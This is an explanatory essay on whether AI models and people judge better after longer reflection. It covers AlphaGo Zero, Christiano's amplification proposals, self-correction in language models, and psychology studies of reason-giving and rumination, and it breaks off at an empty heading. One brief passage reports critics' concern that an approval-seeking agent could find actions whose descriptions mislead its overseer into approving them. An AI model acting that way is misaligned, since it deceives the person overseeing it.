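# When Longer Reflection Makes Judgments Worse, and What That Means for Training Models on Their Own Later Answers

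## The idea of training on later judgments, and when it can work

A first judgment is the answer that a person or an AI model gives before any extra thought, revision or repeated attempt, and a later judgment is the answer the same person or model gives after one of those. In bootstrapping from later judgments, developers train a model so that its first judgment matches its own later judgment, then let the improved model think longer and train it on the result again. The method is attractive because nobody has to write expert answers or grade each attempt. But the later judgment has to be better than the first, and experiments on people and AI models have found many cases where it is worse.

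### The model case: AlphaGo Zero

The clearest success comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game from little more than its rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program combines a fast neural network with a slow search.

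The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes. Given a board position, it outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. This is the program's first judgment. The search then runs 1,600 simulations from the same position. Each one follows a line of play, favouring moves that the network rated highly or that earlier simulations found promising, until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the estimate counts for or against every move that led there. After about 0.4 seconds, the search has a new set of move probabilities, based on how often it visited each move. This is the later judgment, and it is usually much stronger because looking ahead can reveal that a move that seems good loses a group of stones several turns later.

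Training closes the loop. The program plays against itself, using the search to choose every move, and at the end of each game the rules determine the winner. The network's numbers then shift so as to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

where p stands for the network's move probabilities, π for the search's, v for the network's prediction of the result and z for the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. (The full formula has one more term, which keeps the adjustable numbers small.) The squared part pulls the prediction towards the real outcome. The other part pulls the instant choice of move towards the choice that the search arrived at. The tuned network goes back into the search, the search gets stronger, and the next round has a better target.

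Starting from random play, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games and then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about three games in four. Without search, the same network rated 3,055, so search still added 2,130 points. But training had made the network's instant judgment almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, rated 3,144, which had used a search on 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion in 2015.

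None of this relied on the program's judgment of itself. An external check is evidence of correctness that is independent of the model's own judgment, such as a known answer, a test run or a proof checker. In Go, the rules provide one at the end of every game. DeepMind added a second check by requiring each newly trained network to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network before it could generate more training games. The team also trained a network of the same design on the moves of human experts. That network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's did but made for a much weaker player, so matching a teacher closely is useful only to the extent that the teacher is good.

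### Christiano's proposals for questions without a referee

In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's account for general readers, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped to apply the technique to "other structured problems" such as protein folding. Advice on a career or a moral question has no such structure, and no rule determines which answer is best.

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the approval-directed agent, which he illustrated with a machine called Arthur that works for a person called Hugh. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give "if he considered it at length", and it takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to consider every action himself, because Arthur predicts his rating, perhaps from cases that Hugh did think through.

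The usual alternative is an agent that pursues a goal. If the goal is to win at chess, it plays whatever moves win, whereas Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think good on reflection, even if some of them lose. Christiano accepted that limit because he thought such an agent would fail mildly. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, which is a smaller problem than a capable machine working hard toward a slightly wrong goal. Critics answered that an agent that searches through enough actions will eventually find one whose description misleads Hugh into approving it.

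Christiano also saw a problem with very long reflection. It might change a person's priorities and lead to a verdict that would have surprised them at the start. Hugh's judgment after a few hours of thought is closer to what Hugh values now and easier to predict.

Iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's later proposal, turns this into a training loop much like AlphaGo Zero's. In the amplification step, a person answers a hard question by breaking it into parts, giving the parts to several copies of the current model, and combining their replies. This step plays the role that search plays in AlphaGo Zero. In the distillation step, the model is trained to give the combined answer directly. The person then repeats the process with copies of the improved model.

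Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried the loop on five toy problems. In one, the model had to say where an item ends up after up to 64 applications of the same reshuffling. A question about 64 applications splits into two about 32, and so on. A hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person. The model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly slower than a model trained on the true answers, and used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, where direct training needed tens of millions of labelled answers. This is decent evidence that the loop can run stably without an answer key. As Christiano and his colleagues point out, it doesn't show that people can split up real problems this cleanly, because the method for splitting each task was already built into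 the program.

The deeper difference from Go is where the target comes from. OpenAI, the company where Christiano and his colleagues did this work, describes the AlphaGo Zero method as reinforcing an existing training signal, whereas iterated amplification has to build one. The goal in iterated amplification is implicit in how the person combines the pieces. The method works only if several copies of the model working together solve problems better than one copy alone, an assumption the researchers state openly. If they don't, training will run just as smoothly while the answers get worse.

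### Three premises

The case for any loop of this kind needs three things to be true, and each can fail while the others hold.

Training on later judgments works only if they are better than the first ones. In Go, the improvement can be measured, and the later judgments are 2,130 Elo points stronger. On an open-ended question, someone has to define "better", and extra time may produce an answer that is different or more confident without being better.

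Training on later judgments requires that a fast process can predict them with little computation. AlphaGo Zero's network alone captured only part of the search's strength, but that was enough because the system still used search to choose its moves. A model that has to answer alone has no search to help it. Researchers have relied on the same premise in trying to predict people's slow judgments from their quick ones.

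The gain must also hold up over repeated rounds. One round of revision may fix the careless slips and leave nothing the next round can fix, or it may pass on an error that goes unquestioned in every later round. AlphaGo Zero's 400-game test caught rounds that brought no improvement. Without an external check, the process settles when further thought no longer changes the answer, which can happen as easily when the model is consistently wrong as when it is right.

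### The same idea in language models

Most current attempts use language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They answer questions by generating text piece by piece, and many write out a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the final answer. A later judgment can come from a longer trace, a request to revise, or a batch of repeated samples.

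Developers can change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. Distillation trains a model to produce directly the output of a slower procedure, such as a long trace or a revision. Some methods train the model on whichever answer comes up most often over many samples.

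### Repairs and breaks

A second look does two things at once. The repair rate, r, is the share of wrong first judgments that become right. The break rate, b, is the share of right first judgments that become wrong. If a is the accuracy of the first judgments, the accuracy of the later ones is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

The first term is the share of answers that were right and stay right, and the second is the share that were wrong and get fixed. Subtracting a leaves a change of (1 − a)r − ab, which is positive only when a is below r/(r + b). Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls this "an exact accounting identity, not an empirical model". It holds for any set of questions scored twice by the same rule.

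Suppose r is 0.30 and b is 0.10, so the threshold is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right breaks 7 of those answers and repairs 9 of its 30 errors, ending at 72. A model that gets 90 right breaks 9 and repairs 3 of its 10 errors, ending at 84. Both models break and repair answers at the same rates, but the second model's accuracy falls because it starts with more right answers to break and fewer errors to repair.

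If the rates stay fixed, repetition carries both models to the same place:

| Rounds of revision | Accuracy from a 70% start | Accuracy from a 90% start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 72.0% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 73.9% | 78.2% |
| Limit | 75% | 75% |

Each round multiplies the distance from 75% by 1 − r − b, here 0.6. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this recurrence in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, building on the split between keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). They measured the rates in a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy in the next several rounds. The predictions closely matched the results across eight models and eight sets of questions. When they varied the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same. They call the limit an upper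 bound, but this is true only for a model that starts below it, because a model that starts above it gets less accurate as it approaches the limit.

The formula also shows how an external check helps. If something prevents right answers from changing, b is zero, and any repair rate above zero moves accuracy towards 100%. Reitich applies this to published results for the language model GPT-4, which first solved 191 of 200 school arithmetic problems. After unaided revision the score was 183, so at least eight right answers had become wrong. When the experimenters used the answer key to send back only the wrong answers, no right answers could change, and the score rose to 195.

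The more accurate a model is to begin with, the higher its repair rate must be relative to its break rate for revision to help. To break even, a model that starts at 75% accuracy needs a repair rate three times its break rate, and one that starts at 95% needs nineteen times. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports results for two of Meta's Llama models. On arithmetic problems, the smaller one repaired 35% of its errors and broke 19% of its right answers, and its accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. On yes-or-no reading questions, the larger one also repaired 35% of its errors and broke only 5% of its right answers, but it lost about a point because it started at 89%, above the roughly 87% at which those rates break even. Across 29 models with openly available weights, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of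 26 on questions about cause and effect.

Real rates vary with the question and the kind of mistake, though, which limits what anyone can forecast with them. In Reitich's arithmetic tests, predictions of accuracy on a changed mix of problems had about half the error when they used separate rates for each level of nesting instead of a single pooled pair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that a weaker model corrected itself better than a stronger one, and suggested that this was because they made different kinds of mistakes. Slips of calculation, which a careful reread can catch, made up 62% of the weaker model's errors and 22% of the stronger model's. The rest were mostly errors in setting up the problem or in logic, which rereading does less to fix.

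The wording of the revision instruction also matters. Zhang tried five instructions on 11 models, with the first answers held fixed, and the more forceful demands to switch broke more answers than they repaired. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng asked for verification before any change. This cut the break rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 2% to 0%, and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. The gain is tiny because the new prompt only stopped the model from breaking answers. Liu and Meng suspect that raising the repair rate takes training.

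Training can change both rates, sometimes for the worse. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) measured how often a model writes "Wait" partway through its reasoning, a common sign that it is about to revise. After reinforcement learning, the word followed 73.7% of passages with a planted error, up from 47.1%, and 25.4% of passages with no error, up from 19.9%. A model can write "Wait" without changing its answer, so these are not repair and break rates, but they suggest that the same training can make a model both better at noticing mistakes and quicker to doubt sound work. Anyone who retrains a model at every round therefore has to measure r and b again each time. This requires a rule for scoring answers, and where no answer key exists, researchers have to choose a substitute, such as expert ratings.

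## Giving reasons before judging: the jam experiment and its successors

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested whether people judge strawberry jams worse after analysing their reasons. Because no rating of a jam is objectively correct, they used trained tasters' ratings as the standard. Their result became the best-known evidence that thinking can make a judgment worse. Some later researchers instead asked people weeks afterwards whether they were happy with their choices, and others had people predict events, so that each judgment could be scored as right or wrong. The evidence of harm differs from one measure to the next, and most of it comes from small experiments.

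### Jams and college courses

Wilson and Schooler had 49 college students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had rated from good to poor. Before rating them, about half the students wrote why they liked or disliked each jam. The others wrote about why they had chosen their major, so they also spent time writing but weren't prompted to analyse the jams.

The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks go through the results in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. The students who wrote about their majors ranked the jams much as the experts did, with a correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the students who gave reasons, the correlation was 0.11. With five jams and no ties, a rank correlation is

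1 − S/20

where S is the sum, over the jams, of the squared difference between a student's rank and the experts' rank. Swapping the experts' first and third choices gives S = 8 and a correlation of 0.6, close to the control group's figure. A random order gives S = 20 on average, and 0.11 corresponds to about 18, so the students who gave reasons agreed with the experts barely more than chance would produce. Culture Making's *thinking too much about strawberry jam*, a popular retelling, traces the expert ranking to the magazine *Consumer Reports* and adds that these students preferred its worst jam to its favourite.

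In the other experiment, 243 students chose among courses they could take the following semester. Some analysed why they felt as they did about the courses, some rated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. The "expert opinion" here was other students' evaluations of the courses. Both kinds of analysis made students' choices agree less with those evaluations than the control group's did.

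Wilson and Schooler explain the two results differently. Analysing reasons can draw people's attention to the wrong criteria, which they then use to choose. Rating every attribute makes the options look more alike. Suppose a student cares mainly about the lecturer, and rates one course's lecturer 9 out of 10 and another's 3. If the student also rates the timetable, the reading list, the room, the exam and the class size, and gives both courses a 6 on each, the courses average 6.5 and 5.5. The six-point gap has shrunk to one, and a few careless ratings could reverse the order.

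Analysing reasons doesn't seem to flatten preferences in this way. The students who analysed their reasons reached different opinions from the control group, but spread their ratings just as widely.

### From reasons to a new opinion

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, explain the mechanism with the example of a Monet painting. Someone likes the painting without knowing quite why. When asked for reasons on a questionnaire, the person writes down whatever comes to mind easily, is easy to put into words and seems like a sensible reason, perhaps that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject. The person then infers a rather negative opinion from these reasons and adopts it for a while, and any choice made during that time follows it. Later the reasons fade from memory, and the person goes back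 to looking at paintings as before.

On this account, giving reasons does harm only if the first reaction was fairly good and the reasons that come to mind favour a different judgment. Someone who likes a painting and credits its nice colours will still like it, even if the colours aren't why they liked it. Wilson and colleagues expect giving reasons to do little harm when people judge can openers, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one and they are probably the real ones. They also cite evidence that people can dwell on a feeling without disrupting it, as long as they don't try to explain it.

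The jam experiment's result may have a simpler explanation in memory. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have confused or forgotten the tastes and relied on whatever they could describe. Newell and Shanks point to a footnote in the original paper reporting that students who wrote their reasons right after each taste agreed more closely with the experts, though there were only five of them. Newell and Shanks also suspect that some students made their ratings match their written reasons because they thought someone might check.

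### Satisfaction weeks later

Wilson and colleagues themselves objected to using experts' tastes as the standard in the earlier experiments. If people are happy with a jam that experts dislike, nobody has grounds to call it a bad choice. They therefore set out to measure whether people stayed happy with their choices.

Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two were art, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote reasons for liking or disliking each poster, and the experimenter then threw the sheets away. The rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. After the women had rated the posters, the experimenter offered each of them one to take home and left the room. The posters were rolled up with their blank sides out, so the experimenter couldn't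 tell which one a woman had taken. These precautions weaken the suspicion that the women chose posters to be consistent with their reasons, since they had little reason to expect anyone to compare the two.

Of the 21 women who gave no reasons, 20 took an art poster, compared with only 14 of the 22 who gave reasons. An average of 25 days later, a different experimenter reached 40 of them by phone and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied, by about 0.7 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.4. The dissatisfaction seems to have developed after the choice, because on the day the women who gave reasons had rated their poster at least as highly as the others rated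 theirs.

The written reasons fit the proposed mechanism. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 against 0.92 per poster), but for the art posters the balance was closer (1.59 against 1.20). Yet the women who had not analysed their reasons greatly preferred the art posters, so apparently the appeal of the humorous ones is easier to put into words. The opinion implied by each woman's reasons correlated with her later ratings at 0.93 on average.

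Women who gave reasons and still took an art poster averaged 0.10 below the mean on the satisfaction scale, while the control group's art choosers averaged 0.23 above it. This fits less well with the idea that giving reasons causes regret by changing the choice, which implies that the two groups should have been equally content. The six who gave reasons and took a humorous poster did score lowest, at 0.45 below the mean, as Wilson and colleagues predicted. The researchers caution against relying on any of these comparisons, because the women's own choice of poster helped determine their group and some groups were tiny. Still, asking for reasons may lower satisfaction in some way other than by changing the choice.

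Training in art seems to have protected people. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, were:

| Training in art | Art posters, no reasons | Art posters, after reasons | Humorous posters, no reasons | Humorous posters, after reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less | 7.39 | 5.56 | 3.63 | 6.08 |
| More | 6.25 | 6.50 | 4.17 | 4.97 |

Among the women with less training, giving reasons reversed the preference. The suggested explanation is that people who know a subject have mostly consistent beliefs about it, so whichever reasons they recall will support their first reaction. But the researchers had training records for only 35 women, and the difference between the two rows was not statistically significant.

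Wilson and colleagues considered whether a longer effort might undo the harm done by a few minutes of analysis. They mention a study in which people analysed their reasons on four separate occasions, and their attitudes changed about as much as those of people who had done it once.

### Predictions with a right answer

Satisfaction is a better measure of a poster than expert taste, but it is still an opinion. Newell and Shanks write that "precious few" studies show people making objectively worse choices after giving reasons, rather than choices that merely agree less with someone else's.

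The psychologist Nalini Ambady tested the effect of giving reasons on judgments of teachers. Participants watched short clips of college teachers and rated how effective they were. Ambady compared these ratings with those of students taught by the same teachers for a whole semester. One group simply gave its ratings, another counted backwards from 1,000 in nines while watching, a third spent a minute after each clip listing reasons, and a fourth just waited for that minute. The people who listed reasons did much worse than the other three groups, which were about equally accurate. Since the people who only waited did no worse than those who rated without waiting, the harm came from giving reasons and not from the delay.

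Basketball predictions can be checked against the results of the games. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter in a guide to prediction contests on US college basketball, describes an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine (1999). They asked self-described basketball experts to predict the eight games in one round of the national college tournament, in 1995 and 1996. Some of the experts listed three reasons for each prediction, and the others avoided analysis and went by gut feeling. The experts who gave reasons got 65.2% right, and those who didn't got 70.4%. Both groups did worse than the betting market, which got 78.1%.

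The gap is statistically significant, but it is less than half a game in eight, and there were only 16 games over the two years. If writing reasons made people slightly more likely to pick a certain kind of team, one or two surprise results could have produced the whole difference.

Different people made the two sets of predictions, so the repair and break rates are unknown. A break rate of 7% with no repairs could produce the fall from 70.4% to 65.2%, and so could a break rate of 16% with a repair rate of 20%. The jam, poster and teacher experiments have the same limitation, because each compares the people who gave reasons with a control group rather than with their own first judgments.

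Halberstadt and Levine offer two explanations. One is that listing reasons brings specific knowledge to mind, which then outweighs the base rates (the teams' past records). Someone who has to find three reasons may remember a star player's injury and give it more weight than a season of results. The other is that practised fans predict games automatically, much as they ride a bicycle, and do it worse when they think about it. A study by Tina Kiesler and colleagues gives the base-rate explanation some support. They gave people a 25-question test of basketball knowledge, and the highest scorers were the worst at picking winners. Judging by the reasons they gave, these people seemed to have relied too little on past records.

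This seems to conflict with the poster study, which supported the idea that knowledge protects people. Both may be true, because knowledge may keep a preference steady by making the reasons agree but also give a forecaster more details to overrate.

*Going with your Gut*, by Singleton, Reade and Brown, compares the same people's first and later judgments. It studied 150 people who each forecast the scores of all 380 English Premier League football matches in the 2017/18 season and could revise a forecast before the match began. Revisions tended to make the forecasts worse, whatever the forecaster's general ability, and forecasters usually changed the number of goals by too much. But nobody asked them for reasons, and they chose which forecasts to revise, so the result is about second thoughts in general rather than the effect of giving reasons.

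Halberstadt and Wilson (2008), in *Reflections on Conscious Reflection*, treat preferences and predictions separately, and conclude that people should trust their intuitions in some circumstances but not others. Those circumstances are hard to identify because so little evidence on factual judgments has been published. Of the studies they list, one on forecasting sport and one on judging danger were unpublished, and one on scoring Olympic dives had appeared only in a journal supplement. Newell and Shanks, who discuss the jam experiment at length, mention no large replication of it.

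### Giving reasons for political opinions

*Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?* (Blumenau, 2025, *British Journal of Political Science*) reports a far larger experiment. In January 2022, 3,010 people in the UK gave their positions on four of six issues, including the top rate of income tax, the minimum wage and transgender rights. Half of them first wrote down as many reasons as they could for their view. That May and June, 2,545 of the same people answered again under the same conditions, along with 1,438 new participants.

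The experiment tested the theory that voters form an opinion by averaging whatever considerations come to mind. If each consideration is a random draw with variance σ², an average of J of them has variance σ²/J, so the answers of someone who recalls four considerations instead of one should fluctuate half as much. Looking for reasons should therefore make opinions more stable. A rival theory holds that people reach their opinions by feeling and find the reasons afterwards, so looking for more reasons should change little.

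The people who gave reasons spent a median of 69 seconds on an issue before stating a position, compared with 6 seconds for the control group. Their positions were no more stable between the two waves. The correlation between their answers was 0.007 higher than in the control group, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.049. They disagreed with one another as much as the control group did, and on average they stood no further to the left or right. In the original sample, giving reasons made people's views on different issues slightly more consistent, raising the average correlation by 0.086, but among the new participants the rise was only 0.005.

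Wilson and colleagues earlier found that people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons. Blumenau found no consistent difference between people who pay attention to politics and people who don't, and points out that this contrasts with Wilson's findings. Blumenau suggests, among other things, that political feelings are strong enough to direct the search for reasons, so people mostly find reasons for what they already think.

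The two lines of research may also conflict less than they appear to. Nearly everyone finds it easier to praise a funny poster than a Monet, so giving reasons shifted the women's ratings in one direction and changed the group averages. In politics, giving reasons might move some people to the left and others to the right, leaving the averages unchanged. Blumenau also measured whether opinions were stable, consistent and close together, which doesn't show whether they were right, since a person can hold the same mistaken belief about the effects of a minimum wage for decades.

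### Choosing without conscious thought

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made the bolder claim that people make complex choices better if they stop thinking about them consciously. On this theory, conscious thought can handle only a few facts at once, but unconscious thought has much more capacity and keeps weighing the options while the person does something else.

In a typical experiment, people read dozens of facts about four fictional cars, one at a time. Some then think the choice over from memory for a few minutes, while others solve anagrams. In an early version, which Dijksterhuis and colleagues published in *Science* in 2006, 60% of the people who solved anagrams chose the best car. Only 25% of those who deliberated did, the same rate as guessing would produce.

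Dijksterhuis's theory differs from Wilson's, which says that people produce misleading reasons when they have to explain a feeling. Wilson's account doesn't require unconscious thought to be better than conscious thought, so evidence against Dijksterhuis's theory doesn't count against the effect of giving reasons.

In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* (2008), Acker repeated the experiment with 98 Australian students and found no clear advantage for distraction. Acker then pooled 17 experiments and found a significant advantage in only five, which had the largest effects and the smallest samples. Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues replied in 2011 with a larger analysis. They found an average advantage of 0.22 standard deviations and argued that the advantage depends on conditions such as the complexity of the choice and the kind of puzzle used as a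 distraction.

In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) designed an experiment to meet those conditions. They showed 399 Dutch-speaking students twelve properties of each of four cars or apartments, with each property shown for 2.5 seconds. The best option had nine desirable properties, two others had six and the worst had three. Every student made one choice after deliberating and another after doing a word-search puzzle for three minutes. The students picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberation and 61.9% of the time after the puzzle, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

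Six earlier experiments by supporters of the theory had together found 62% after distraction and 31% after deliberation. Nieuwenstein and colleagues calculated that their own data were 7.8 times as likely if distraction has no advantage as if it has the kind of advantage those experiments suggest. This is good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a small one, since a difference of 3.7 points in a sample of this size is compatible with a true advantage of up to about 10 points.

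Nieuwenstein and colleagues also collected 61 published comparisons of distraction and deliberation. Twelve significantly favoured distraction, four significantly favoured deliberation and 45 showed no significant difference. The average advantage for distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, but the favourable results came from the smaller studies, as we would expect if small studies with disappointing results tend to stay unpublished. After a standard correction that added ten presumed missing results, the average fell to 0.018, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.14. The correction assumes that unpublished studies explain the pattern, but the large experiment supports the same conclusion without that assumption.

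The measure of a good choice is questionable here too, because counting desirable properties gives a car's cupholders the same weight as its fuel economy. Some researchers, including Newell and Shanks, instead asked participants how much each property mattered to them. Most people chose the option their own weights favoured, whether they had deliberated, been distracted or answered at once.

Researchers have published less on the theory since 2011, but Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022) shows citations still rising. The failed replication does not support deliberation either. Students who could stop whenever they liked deliberated for 23 seconds on average and chose the best option 56.9% of the time. Those who had to deliberate for the full three minutes chose it 59.4% of the time, which is not significantly better. The facts were no longer on the screen, so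 the extra time gave them no new information.

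## Rumination: repeated thought that does not solve the problem

People who feel low sometimes go over the same troubles for weeks, often hoping to understand them better. Psychologists call this rumination. Susan Nolen-Hoeksema set out the main theory of it in *Responses to depression and their effects on the duration of depressive episodes* (1991). According to this theory, people ruminate when they respond to a depressed mood by focusing on their symptoms and their possible causes and consequences, and they stay depressed longer than people who distract themselves.

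*The Consequences of Dysphoric Rumination* (Lyubomirsky and Tkach, 2003) gives the example of someone who keeps thinking "Why haven't I been able to just snap out of this?" The question is about a real problem, but a person can repeat it all evening without deciding anything. In deliberate problem-solving, the person works out what is wrong, thinks of several things to do about it, picks one and does it.

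Many people believe rumination helps. In research that Lyubomirsky and Tkach cite, 80% of self-described ruminators and all participants with major depression reported benefits, such as insight into their problems.

### Eight minutes of guided rumination

Surveys can show that people who ruminate more are more depressed, but not which causes the other. In the 1990s Sonja Lyubomirsky and Nolen-Hoeksema ran experiments in which they told some students to ruminate. Some of the students were dysphoric, meaning already in a low mood, and others were not. For eight minutes, some students in each group followed prompts about their feelings and character, such as "Think about the kind of person you are". The rest pictured things unrelated to themselves, such as the size of the Statue of Liberty.

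In an experiment published in 1995, the students then imagined several problems, such as a friend who seems to be avoiding them, and wrote down in detail how they would resolve each one. The exercise follows the Means-Ends Problem-Solving test, in which people are given the beginning and end of a situation and fill in the steps between. Raters score how effective the steps would be, favoring plans that would do much good and little harm in both the short and long term.

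Lyubomirsky and Tkach report that dysphoric students who had ruminated wrote less effective plans than any other group. Dysphoric students who had thought about other things did better, and students in an ordinary mood followed the rumination prompts without harm, so neither low mood alone nor the prompts alone can explain the result. The researchers found the same pattern again in 1999.

Wisco and Nolen-Hoeksema (2009) consider two reasons why the harm might require both dysphoria and self-focus. Dysphoric people may have negative associations with themselves, so that even a neutral question about their character brings something bad to mind. Or they may arrive at the laboratory sad, and the sadness affects what they think of.

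The experiments are limited as evidence about longer thought. The students spent the eight minutes thinking about themselves, not about the problems they later had to solve. Nobody collected their plans beforehand, so the repair and break rates are unknown. Distraction also lifted the mood of dysphoric students, so part of the gap may be a benefit of distraction. The scores are only raters' opinions, since nobody carried out the plans.

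Rumination doesn't always make the answer worse. In experiments from 1999, students listed their three biggest problems and proposed solutions. Dysphoric students who had ruminated came up with sensible solutions, such as studying harder or spending less money, but said they were less likely to act on them.

### Why more time doesn't correct the error

Experiments on memory suggest how rumination could distort a judgment. In work from 1998 that Lyubomirsky and Tkach describe, dysphoric students who ruminated for eight minutes recalled more negative memories than dysphoric students who thought about something else. They also judged that bad events, such as unfair punishment by their parents, had happened to them more often. Nobody could check these answers against the students' lives. But the experimenters decided who would ruminate, so there is no reason to think the ruminating group had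 a worse past, and the difference in their estimates can be attributed to the rumination.

A simple calculation shows why thinking for longer wouldn't fix this. Suppose that a share q of someone's meetings with a friend went badly, but that in a low mood a larger share m of the meetings that come to mind are bad ones. If the person recalls n separate meetings and estimates from those, the estimate will be m on average, with a standard error of

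√(m(1 − m)/n)

Suppose the true figure, q, is 0.4 and m is 0.7. Four memories give an estimate of about 0.7 with a standard error of 0.23, so the true figure is a little over one standard error away. With sixty-four memories, the estimate is still about 0.7, but the standard error falls to 0.06, which puts the true figure about five standard errors away. The error of 0.3 is as large as before, but the person now has what looks like strong evidence for the wrong estimate. If the same four memories keep coming back, the person has no more evidence than at the start, though it may feel like more.

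In general, a second look can correct an answer if it turns up something the first look missed. Retrieving the same kind of material repeatedly takes more time without adding independent evidence. The reasons people list for liking a poster can be similarly one-sided. A language model that checked its answer ten times with the same faulty reasoning would gain nothing from the last nine checks.

A person's sense of progress is a poor guide to whether extra thought is helping. Watkins and Roberts (2020), in *Reflecting on rumination*, review experiments in which rumination made people worse at solving problems, and note that ruminators still report more insight into those problems.

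The role of mood in human rumination does not carry over to language models. In *Ruminative self-focus and negative affect*, Moberly and Watkins gave 93 adults a watch that beeped eight times a day for a week. At each beep, people rated how sad, anxious and irritated they were, and how much they were focusing on their feelings and problems. More of this focus at one beep predicted a worse mood at a later one, and a worse mood predicted more of this focus. Brooding and bad mood could therefore prolong each other for days. The study gives no reason to expect the same pattern in a language model, and a model that repeats itself isn't ruminating in the sense these psychologists study.

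### "Why" questions and "how" questions

People who ruminate and people who picture the Statue of Liberty differ in both how much they think about their troubles and how they think about them. The psychologist Edward Watkins and colleagues separated these differences by having two groups think about themselves, one abstractly and the other concretely. *Development and validation of a measure of concrete and abstract thinking* gives "why is this always happening to me?" as an example of an abstract thought and "what can I do next?" as a concrete one.

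Watkins and Michelle Moulds found that depressed people became better at solving social problems when they focused on themselves concretely, for instance on how they felt inside (*In the here and now*). So paying attention to one's feelings doesn't seem harmful in itself. Abstract questions may do harm because their answers are too general to act on. Someone who asks "Why do my friends leave me out?" may conclude "Because I'm boring", which seems to explain every occasion and suggests nothing to do. If they ask instead what happened last Friday, they may remember that the invitation went to a group chat they had left.

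*Why is rumination unhelpful in adolescents?* (Leigh, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to pupils aged 11 to 16 at a London school. The researchers chose pupils whose scores for symptoms of depression were in the top or bottom quarter of their year. Each pupil did four two-minute exercises that trained either an abstract or a concrete style of thinking. Two exercises were about imagined mishaps, such as having to miss a friend's party, and two were about real events from the past week that had made the pupil sad. The abstract group worked from questions like "why did this happen to me?", and the concrete group from questions like "what did I notice?"

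The pupils then kept to their assigned style while they described how they would solve four social problems, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood. The results for the 95 pupils in the final sample were:

| Total over four problems | Abstract thinking | Concrete thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Steps towards a solution | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Effectiveness (each problem rated on a 7-point scale) | 15.6 | 18.7 |

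The gap in effectiveness is large, at about 0.9 standard deviations, and it remained significant after the researchers adjusted for changes in the pupils' sadness. In a second experiment, 81 pupils listed things they expected to happen to them. Those thinking abstractly listed more bad events than those thinking concretely, but not significantly fewer good ones.

These results are good evidence that the form of thought matters even when training time is equal. They don't show that abstract thinking made anyone worse, because there was no group without training, and concrete thinking may have made the other pupils better. The person who scored all the answers wasn't blind to each pupil's group, but a second, blind scorer checked a fifth of the data and agreed closely.

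Leigh and colleagues were surprised to also find the effect in pupils with few symptoms of depression, since studies of adults had found it only in people who were depressed or in a low mood. They suggest that adolescents' habits of thought may be easier to change, or that adolescents are more vulnerable to this kind of thinking. The exercises themselves may also have caused the low mood, since even the pupils with few symptoms ended the session sadder, by about 1.1 points on a 10-point scale. The statistical adjustment makes it unlikely that mood explains the difference between the two styles, but it can't show that the styles would differ among pupils who weren't sad at all.

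### The case for rumination

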